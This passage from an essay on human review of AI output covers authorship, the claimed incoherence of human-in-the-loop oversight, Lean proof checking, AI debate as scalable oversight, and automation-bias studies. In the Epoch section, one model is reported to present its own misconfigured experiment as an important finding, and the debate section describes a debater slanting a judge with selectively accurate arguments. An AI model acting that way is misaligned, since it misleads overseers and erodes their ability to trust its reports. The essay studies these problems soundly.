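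The man thought of his explanation after the poem was finished, though it may be sincere and even a good interpretation. If he had cared about lighthouses instead of moorings, he would have typed the same prompts and accepted the same draft. He therefore fails the condition that reasons affect the trajectory, which Cao includes partly to exclude reasons that people invent afterwards. He also never redirected the work, although he could have.

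Both cases involve the same number of rounds and the same final right to accept or reject. An outsider would need the sequence of prompts and drafts to tell them apart. Even that might not be enough, because it would show that the woman rejected the consoling verse but not how carefully she thought about it. Cao admits that an articulate person may explain choices well without having controlled them, and that someone who did control them may struggle to explain them.

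The woman still might not own the poem under American law. She decided what it was about, how it ended and what to leave out, but if the model wrote every line, the Copyright Office could treat her decisions as ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. She would have a stronger claim to the final list if she wrote it herself. Cao's four conditions help explain why she deserves more credit than the man, which a rule about prompts alone can't do, but Cao doesn't offer them as a copyright test or as sufficient for authorship.

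### Credit for a poem and responsibility for a summary

Copyright is meant to encourage human creativity, and Shira Perlmutter, head of the U.S. Copyright Office, argues in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that protecting expression determined by a machine would undermine that aim. A police force has no similar reason to care whether its officers wrote their own summaries. If a language model writes every word about the pub fight, and the officer reliably keeps misleading drafts out of the file, the officer has the kind of control that matters for safety without being the author.

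Conversely, a person could satisfy all of Cao's conditions while producing something very harmful. They could spend forty rounds perfecting a fraudulent email, changing their mind about the tone and overruling the model whenever it added a warning, and they would deserve most of the credit for writing it. Cao says explicitly that the purpose of control in creative work is to sustain agency and authorship, not safety.

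Rejecting bad outputs does much more for safety than for authorship. A person who rejects nine bad pictures and accepts the tenth has made none of them, but each misleading summary that an officer rejects is a possible mistake prevented. Unpredictable wording therefore threatens safety less than authorship, as long as the officer can recognise bad drafts in time.

Changing one's reasons in response to a draft is also riskier in police work than in poetry. The woman was right to let an unexpected mooring change what her poem was about, since she could reasonably decide for herself that she preferred the change. But if an officer reads a draft that calls one man "aggressive" and then starts to see the fight that way, the officer's reasons have changed without any new evidence. The officer needs to check the new view against the six statements.

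Cao's condition about trajectory is more useful to the police. An officer who says afterwards that the push was too minor to include may be giving the real reason for leaving it out, or may be excusing an omission they hadn't noticed. Earlier drafts and notes could help show which is true, whereas the number of prompts the officer typed, like Allen's 624, would only indicate how much effort they had put in.

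## The argument that reviewing open-ended output is incoherent

An officer who checks every draft summary against the six witness statements may use up most of the time the model saved. Relins and Birks argue more generally that the human-in-the-loop principle is "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks proposed for general-purpose AI. If they are right, better training and clearer screens won't make the principle work, because its supporters want two incompatible things.

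Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A narrow tool, such as a credit score, leaves the human a separate job. The human doesn't check the tool's calculation, but decides whether the result makes sense given everything else they know.
2. A general-purpose model that summarises or assesses documents does the analysis that the human would otherwise have done.
3. To find an error in that analysis, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently.
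4. A reviewer who can do this gains little from the model, because its analysis is redundant or the reviewer has to repeat the work.
5. A reviewer who can't do this can't verify the output.
6. Therefore, an organisation can't have both the savings from automating the analysis and the safety of human judgement over it.

The loan officer does have a separate job, as premise 1 says, and can spot a mistyped age without recalculating the score. The separation is less clear for facial recognition, which Relins and Birks also count as narrow. When software suggests that a face on CCTV matches a photograph in a database, the officer compares the two faces, which is the same task the software performed. The check is still worthwhile because the software may have searched a million photographs and the officer has to look at only one. Reviewing a narrow tool's output can therefore make sense even when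 the person and the tool do the same task, as long as checking a suggestion is much quicker than finding it.

Premise 2 is mostly true of the witness summary, although the officer may have information that the model lacks, for example about an earlier threat between the two men.

Premise 4 is too strong. An officer who reviews a report drafted from body camera audio was usually at the scene and may know exactly what the report should say, but still needs a written report. The model can save the officer the work of writing it, even if the draft adds nothing to what the officer knows.

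Whether the conclusion follows depends on how long checking takes. Let *W* be the time needed to do the work by hand, *P* the time needed to get a draft from the model, and *C* the time needed to check it. If a fraction *q* of drafts pass the check and the officer redoes the rest from scratch, the average time per summary is *P* + *C* + (1 − *q*)*W*. The model saves time whenever

*P* + *C* < *qW*.

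If the work takes 50 minutes by hand, a draft takes one minute, and 90% of drafts pass while the rest are redone by hand, the model saves time as long as checking takes less than 44 minutes. Combining savings with safety would be incoherent only if an adequate check always took about as long as the work itself. Relins and Birks also make a milder claim, that the promised automation is achievable "only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed". This describes a trade-off, which an organisation can manage well or badly.

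### Proofs that a computer can check

Premise 3 is false as a general rule, because checking an answer often takes much less work than producing one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anybody can confirm that 83 × 97 works. They can also reject 83 × 96 at once without knowing the right answer, because its product must be even and 8,051 is odd.

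The strongest case comes from mathematics. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, which a program can check line by line. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million separate declarations and report that Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, verified every logical step.

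Anthropic's agents had finished a similar project in August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. People occasionally suggested priorities, but they contributed only one line to the mathematics or the code, a statement of the theorem to prove, according to a companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

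Reading the classification proof at one line a second, without sleeping, would take about 500 days. People don't have to read it all to know that it is valid, but they do have to make sure that it proves the right theorem.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives an example of a misstated theorem. Buzzard writes a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem for all "natural numbers". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would reject any proof of it.

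A statement that is true but weaker than the intended theorem is more dangerous than a false one, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of the 290 cases with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who heard that the paper came with checked code could easily think it did.

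This part of the review was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem. A comparison program confirmed that Anthropic's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library, which human experts check carefully. The classification is harder to review, even though its formal statement can be just a few lines long, as *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) showed before anyone had a formal proof. Those lines depend on the definitions of all the groups on the list, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines in Axiom's version, and Buzzard hadn't met anybody who claimed to have checked the sporadic ones carefully.

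He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it admits extra groups, since a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove. Even so, 5,600 lines are about 0.013% of the total.

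People also have to trust the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made a bogus proof of a few lines appear valid. The bug was outside the kernel, in a function for cutting up text. A careful reviewer could still have become suspicious, because the proof's list of assumptions included one that relied on Lean's compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent programs also checked it. Running the check can require a powerful computer. Buzzard's ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores.

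All of this depends on having a formal specification. The rules of logic determine whether each step follows, and the theorem's statement determines where the steps must end. Any valid proof of the theorem is acceptable. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but this leaves them far less to check than the whole proof.

A police force can't review witness summaries this way, because nobody has written a criterion that separates every fair summary from every unfair one.

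The same text can be easy to check for one purpose and open-ended for another. Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean code prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most of the code isn't yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib. Anthropic also doesn't think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can understand, and Lean can't check whether an explanation is clear.

### Fabrications and omissions

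A reviewer can look for particular errors without a complete specification. Suppose the six witness statements run to 24 pages, and an officer needs 30 minutes to read them and 20 more to write a summary. A model drafts the summary in one minute, and the software links each of the draft's 20 factual claims to the passage that supposedly supports it. But the draft mentions a knife that no witness saw and leaves out the push.

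| What the officer does with the draft | Total time | Finds the invented knife? | Finds the missing push? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the draft | 3 minutes | No | No |
| Follows all 20 links, at 30 seconds each | 11 minutes | Yes | No |
| Reads all six statements, then the draft | 36 minutes | Yes | Yes |

The table is based on the generous assumption that the officer notices every discrepancy they come across. Following the links takes 39 minutes less than writing the summary by hand, and it shows that the knife is unsupported, because the link for that claim leads to a passage that doesn't mention one. It doesn't show that the draft leaves out the push, because the draft has no link for a claim it doesn't make.

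To rule out fabrications, the officer has to confirm that the statements support every claim in the summary, which takes longer when the summary is longer. Ruling out omissions takes longer when the statements are longer, because the officer has to check that the summary includes every important fact in them. The officer also has to decide which facts are important, since most of what is in 24 pages doesn't belong in a one-page summary. Facial recognition has the same weakness, because an officer can reject a wrong match but can't notice the right photograph if the software never suggested it.

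The full check still saves 14 minutes (28%) in this example, because the officer doesn't have to write the summary, but following the links saves 78%. If the force plans its staffing around the larger saving, its officers won't have time to look for omissions. Relins and Birks identify this practical danger, which can arise even if the two aims are compatible in principle.

An officer could also follow the links and then read two of the six statements, chosen at random. This takes 21 minutes and gives a 60% chance of reading at least one of the two that mention the push. Reading three takes 26 minutes and raises the chance to 80%. A list of standard questions, such as whether anybody provoked the suspect, would help with predictable omissions.

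The force could also reserve the full check for important cases, but Relins and Birks doubt it could identify those cases in advance. An incident summary may look like routine administration until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

### Asking a second model to find the faults

If a second model flags that the summary leaves out the push and cites a page in each of two statements, the officer can read two passages instead of 24 pages.

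The theoretical version of this idea is called debate. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated to judge directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out how little a human would have to judge. One of their examples is training a model to write legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but experts can't read every long contract that the model produces in training. A simplified version of their procedure is:

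1. One model gives an answer and sets out its reasoning in many small steps.
2. A rival model looks for a faulty step and can stop the debate by pointing to one.
3. A human judges only the disputed step, and that judgement decides who wins.
4. If the rival never objects, the answer stands.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. An honest model can also win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

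Unlike Lean, debate doesn't need a formal specification, because the human supplies the standard for the disputed step. Debate can save a reviewer time, but people must already have a standard for judging the whole chain of reasoning and be able, in principle, to apply it through careful analysis, even if that would take years.

The theory allows human judges to vary, but a procedure based on their judgements must return "yes" more than two-thirds of the time when the right answer is yes, and less than one-third of the time when it is no. If competent officers are evenly split over whether a summary without the push is acceptable, the question has no right answer in this sense.

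Human judges also take part only during training. In use, the first model's answer stands unless the second model objects, so a police force that adopted this procedure unchanged would have no human in the loop for any particular summary. The force could show the objections to an officer, but the officer would then depend on the second model to detect the push.

Anthropic's agents used a simpler form of mutual checking. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. This saved effort, but Lean would have rejected any proof of a false statement anyway. A police force has no equivalent to Lean for checking its summaries.

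A further limit applies even when the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often choose among several accurate arguments, and that this choice can influence what the judge believes about other matters. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe using evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. All the evidence may be accurate, but the judge comes away with an untested view about who is to blame.

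The result comes from a mathematical model, so it doesn't establish how often real systems do this. Holland and colleagues show that looking for a consistent slant across many rounds can reduce the problem, but this gives the verifier more work. An AI model's argument about the push could have a similar effect if it quoted only the witness who most disliked the man in the red jacket. The officer might correctly restore the push and still form a worse opinion of the man than the six statements justify.

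### Supervising people whose work one could not do

People routinely rely on experts whose work they couldn't reproduce. A patient can't check a surgeon's technique, and a transport minister can't recalculate the load on a bridge. If meaningful supervision always required being able to redo the work, much ordinary management would be incoherent too.

The history of Fermat's Last Theorem helps show what supports this trust. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians spent two months checking it before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. Few people who accept the theorem have read the 129-page published proof. The rest rely on specialists who have, and on the fact that other specialists had the ability and motive to find mistakes.

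Trust of this kind doesn't guarantee that every step is right. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, see the classification of finite simple groups as a chance to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. According to Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the 1986 proof of one of its key components depended on a false assertion. Mathematicians relied on that proof for 40 years, and the error came to light only when Axiom formalised the classification. The component is true, and Axiom proved it another way. Axiom lists 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record in all.

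Relins and Birks argue that reviewing a model's analysis is different from reviewing a colleague's, because the quality of a colleague's reasoning is some guide to the quality of the conclusion, whereas a model can be persuasive without being reliable. They cite a study of 19 language models with nearly 77,000 participants, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. That study concerned political persuasion, so it doesn't show that a better written police summary is likely to be less accurate. But it gives officers a reason not to assume that a summary is accurate because it is convincing.

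Other grounds for trusting a human expert apply only partly to a model. A force can question a model, as it can a colleague, but can't discipline it or threaten its career. It can build a track record of the model's work, but Relins and Birks warn that evidence about one version doesn't show how its successors will perform. A human expert's abilities also change, but seldom as abruptly as a model's can after a software update.

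The comparison is also weak as a defence of human review because trust in experts mostly doesn't come from checking each piece of their work. Suppose a panel of officers compared 1,000 of a model's summaries with the original statements and found only five unacceptable. A supervisor might then reasonably rely on the next summary without reading the statements. The panel's work would justify that reliance, and an approval click from somebody who hadn't read the statements would add almost nothing.

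Relins and Birks leave room for trust based on this sort of evidence. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have methods and findings adequate for specific policing tasks. They call this standard achievable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that no agreed standard of success exists for most of what people now ask these systems to do. If nobody could ever say what makes a witness summary acceptable, the pause would never end. Their proposal makes sense only if police forces can settle enough of the standard, one task at a time, to make testing worthwhile.

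### Which tasks the argument covers

Of the three properties that make output open-ended, the size of the space and the number of acceptable answers matter little to whether it can be reviewed, since neither prevents Lean from checking a proof. The missing specification matters much more, but it isn't enough to make review incoherent. Nobody can completely specify a good eulogy beforehand, but the family can judge one in the few minutes it takes to read, because they already know the person who died and their own reaction is a large part of the standard.

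The argument is strongest when no complete specification exists and the reviewer has to study a lot of unfamiliar material to judge the output.

| Task | Complete specification? | What the reviewer has to study | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Yes | The statement, definitions and assumptions | No |
| A eulogy reviewed by the family | No | The text | No |
| A translation reviewed by a bilingual reader | In part | The source, sentence by sentence | In part |
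| A police report reviewed by an officer who was there | No | Mainly the text | In part |
| A summary reviewed by someone new to the six statements | No | All six statements | Mostly |
| An assessment based on thousands of files | No | More than anyone has time to read | Almost entirely |

A translation is easier to check for omissions than a summary, because it should contain a counterpart to nearly everything in the source. The officer who was at the scene can remember a push and notice that the text leaves it out, but may also have reasons to prefer the version without it.

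When a police force has thousands of files, the alternative to using the model may be no analysis, because no force would pay people to read everything. Relins and Birks themselves see promise in using general-purpose AI to find hidden patterns in large volumes of police data. How well a person can check the result depends on the kind of finding. A detective can check whether the same van appears in three burglary files by opening those files, but can't confirm a finding that the burglaries are unconnected without reading the rest.

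## How well people review generated text and code

An officer who has all six statements and enough time to read them could still miss the push. The argument that review is incoherent is about what a reviewer would have to do to find an error. Experiments can measure how often reviewers find errors, and most of the useful experiments have involved doctors or programmers.

### Four faulty drafts out of eighteen

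More than 100 health systems use generative AI to draft replies to messages that patients send their doctors through online portals. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts. They gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply to edit and "send".

Four of the replies contained serious errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

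PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each error in a set of AI-drafted replies to patients, and that the average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four faulty drafts. Even so, 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

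These doctors had an easier job than the police officer, because they didn't have to read 24 pages of statements and their training covered the relevant medicine. Yet only five of the 20 noticed the problem with the reply about the child. Given their training, lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the misses. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

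The study was small and used fictitious patients. It had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how many of these mistakes doctors would have made without AI.

Doctors seem choosier in real use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also reports low uptake in live trials and edits to nearly every draft before sending. But the New York system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, so low use doesn't necessarily show careful review. A doctor may also discard a draft for being too long and then miss a dangerous error in the next one.

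### Counting the errors that survive

Let *e* be the share of drafts that contain an error, and *d* the share of those faulty drafts that the reviewer catches and corrects. The share of drafts still wrong after review is

*e*(1 − *d*).

In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, *e* was 4/18, or 22%, and *d* was about one third, so about 15% of the replies were still wrong when the doctors sent them. The researchers chose how many faulty drafts to include, so this figure doesn't estimate the error rate in real clinics.

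Reviewers sometimes do much better. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a *d* of about 88%. Part of the reason may be that a transcript has a fairly definite standard, the words somebody spoke. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a precise comparison.

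*d* depends on the kinds of errors a model makes as well as on the reviewer. Suppose 6% of a model's witness summaries contain an invented fact, another 4% omit something important, and officers catch 90% of the inventions but only 20% of the omissions. After review, 3.8% of the summaries are still bad. If a new model stops inventing facts but omits just as much, *e* falls from 10% to 4%. The share of bad summaries on file falls only from 3.8% to 3.2%, because *d* has dropped from 62% to 20% even though the officers are as careful as before.

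*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of AI-drafted discharge notes, gives some support for treating the two kinds of error separately. It reports one invention in 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but 21 of the 36 notes that the six doctors wrote by hand for the same cases left out the same item as the draft. It is hard to call an omission an error if most doctors would have made it too, so even *e* depends on a standard that somebody has to choose.

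The share of errors that reviewers catch may also fall as a model gets better, if people check its output less carefully because it is usually right. The invented figures below show what could happen to 10,000 summaries.

| | *e* | *d* | Bad summaries after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 90% | 100 |
| New model, equally alert officers | 2% | 90% | 20 |
| New model, less alert officers | 2% | 40% | 120 |

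In the last row, the new model makes a fifth as many errors as the old one, but more errors reach the file than with the old model. This happens whenever *d* falls below 50%. It is unknown whether real reviewers' attention drops that far. Biro and colleagues didn't vary the error rate, so their explanation for why the doctors missed errors remains a hypothesis.

An organisation can't learn the error rate, *e*, by asking reviewers how many errors they find. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who use AI to write up consultations, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. They were reporting *e* × *d*, the error rate multiplied by the share of errors they caught. A GP who finds errors in 20% of notes might be catching every error, or might be catching half while 40% of the notes are wrong. To tell which, somebody has to check the notes the GP approved.

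### Wrong advice from a language model

Randomised trials give better evidence about the effect of an AI system's mistakes, because they compare similar people who received different advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

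Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the flawed recommendations lowered scores only in those three cases, the average loss there was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

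The course didn't fully protect the doctors from incorrect AI advice, but it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI advice, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which diagnostic accuracy was much lower with incorrect AI recommendations than without them. The same review reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify. Explanations don't consistently help, and sometimes increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation. These findings are a concern for the officer with six statements to read, especially if the summary comes with a fluent explanation of how the model chose what to include.

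A warning about the particular case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial published in 2026, 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, colored from green to red like a traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

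This supports using other models to direct a reviewer's attention. The improvement could be small, though, and the trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. If all three models missed the push, a green light might make officers less likely to open the statements.

### Code that passes the tests

Software projects have reviewed open-ended work for decades. A programmer proposes a change to a project's code in a "pull request", and a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, either merges the change or asks for revisions. Unit tests partly specify what the code should do, so researchers can compare which changes pass the tests with which changes people accept.

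METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared automated tests with human review in a small study, *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed all the relevant tests 38% of the time. Researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly implement the main function. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original human work on the tasks.

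The researchers weren't maintainers of those projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code. METR dealt with both problems in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, mixed with human ones, without knowing which were which. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores code automatically.

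To see how consistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader.

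The maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions, but they rejected others because they broke other code or didn't solve the original problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that even experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes the unit tests. On METR's figures, a maintainer would reject about half of the changes that a developer merged on that assumption.

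The 68% figure means that maintainers turned down nearly a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, so whether a change is good enough must depend partly on who reviews it and when. METR found that the disagreement was mostly about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. The maintainers also worked without the usual automatic checks, and standards may have changed since the original merge. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that the code was bad. METR used the maintainers' decisions as its standard, so the study can't show how many bugs they missed.

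The study also doesn't rule out that the models could have done better. They had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work. Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions, although METR found this in only one of the 27 issues it checked.

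Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, tried to write down more of what maintainers want. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), more than 20 maintainers of 36 open-source projects built its FrontierCode benchmark, spending more than 40 hours on each task. They separated "blockers", such as wrong results or poor performance, from faults that wouldn't necessarily stop a merge. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. The benchmark shows that experts can specify much of their judgement in advance. But 40 hours is reasonable only for a task that many models will attempt, and a police force couldn't spend that long writing criteria for a single incident such as a pub fight.

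### Grading open-ended work by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to its own jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the criteria on average.

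A score of 65% still means a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised such work from an employee. The remaining 35% may also include the hardest parts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it, and a reviewer had to check the experiment's setup to find the mistake.

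A designer could see other faults at a glance, just as a family can judge a eulogy by reading it. For example, when Claude Fable 5.1 designed a graphic in Epoch's style, it included so much information that the graphic was hard to read.

Epoch tested six newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Hand grading showed a large difference between two models that were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model make the final judgment on its own summaries.

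These tests evaluated the models rather than the graders. Epoch's staff knew the work well and were deliberately looking for faults. An employee who just wants to finish a report may be much less demanding.

### Screening for breast cancer

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a narrower task, mammography screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer.

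In breast cancer screening, the question is always whether a woman needs further tests, so researchers can measure how often an AI system gets the answer wrong before anyone relies on it. They can also learn later about many of the cancers that screening missed, because those cancers cause symptoms or show up in other examinations. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although this could have been due to chance. Police forces have no equivalent of these later diagnoses to show them what a review missed.

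Radiologists often follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

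So people can show severe automation bias on a bounded task too. The Swedish researchers compared two complete ways of screening and didn't plant any errors, so their trial doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. But if radiologists and AI together find more cancers without more false alarms, a hospital has a good reason to use the combination even if the radiologists rarely overrule the AI correctly. The main advantage of a bounded task may be that an organisation can find out whether its arrangement works, rather than that each reviewer is better at spotting errors.

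*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combinations did worse on tasks that involved making a decision, such as classifying an image, but showed gains on tasks that involved creating content. Those gains are surprising if open-ended output is so hard to review.

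Part of the explanation is that the experiments measured different things. A person can improve a draft by adding a good idea and still miss its worst mistake, so a better final text doesn't imply a high *d*. The meta-analysis also covered relatively few creation tasks, and its experiments predate most of the models discussed here.

The losses in decision tasks partly reflect the demanding comparison. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a trial of 50 doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. The combination was therefore no worse than a doctor alone but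 much worse than the model alone. The Swedish trial compared radiologists with and without AI, so its good result doesn't contradict the meta-analysis.

### When the reviewer is wrong

The formula *e*(1 − *d*) assumes that reviewers never spoil a good draft. If they introduce an error into a share *f* of the drafts that were fine, the share that is wrong after review becomes

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

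The better a model is, the more accurate its reviewer has to be to improve its output. Suppose 2% of drafts are bad, and the reviewer corrects half of these but spoils 1% of the good ones. Then 1.98% of the drafts are wrong after review, almost as many as before. If the model got 20% of drafts wrong, the same reviewer would cut the errors to 10.8%.

Reviewers can be wrong even when they have a reference answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers had first counted as wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but the model found errors in those solutions and its answers turned out to be right.

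The physicists could settle each disagreement by redoing the mathematics because the calculations were well defined. But if an officer restores the mention of the push and the model's next draft drops it, repeating the process won't show which of them is right. A force that always sided with either the officer or the model would count every disagreement as the other's error.

### What changes with newer models

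Most of these experiments used models that are now old. The trial in Pakistan used GPT-4o, and the newest model in METR's maintainer study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's *Notes* listed no later study of this kind by 22 November 2026, so METR's acceptance rates are a poor guide to the code that agents write now. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to be improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that had led the field when they were released.

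The results of the experiments with planted errors depend less on which model was used. A doctor who accepts a bad recommendation because it looks plausible might well do the same whatever system produced it, and Dratsch and colleagues didn't use a real AI system. But researchers choose which errors to plant, and a newer model may make mistakes that are rarer, subtler or concentrated in unusual cases. The studies of doctors therefore show that people can miss serious errors in their own field, but not what share of a current model's errors they would miss.

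Better models will also make that share harder to measure. If one summary in ten is bad, an audit of 1,000 should contain about 100 bad ones, enough for a reasonable estimate of how many the officers catch. If only one in 1,000 is bad, auditors would have to compare about 100,000 summaries with the original statements to find 100 bad ones. Planting errors would take far less work, but the result would depend on whether the planted errors resembled those the model still makes.

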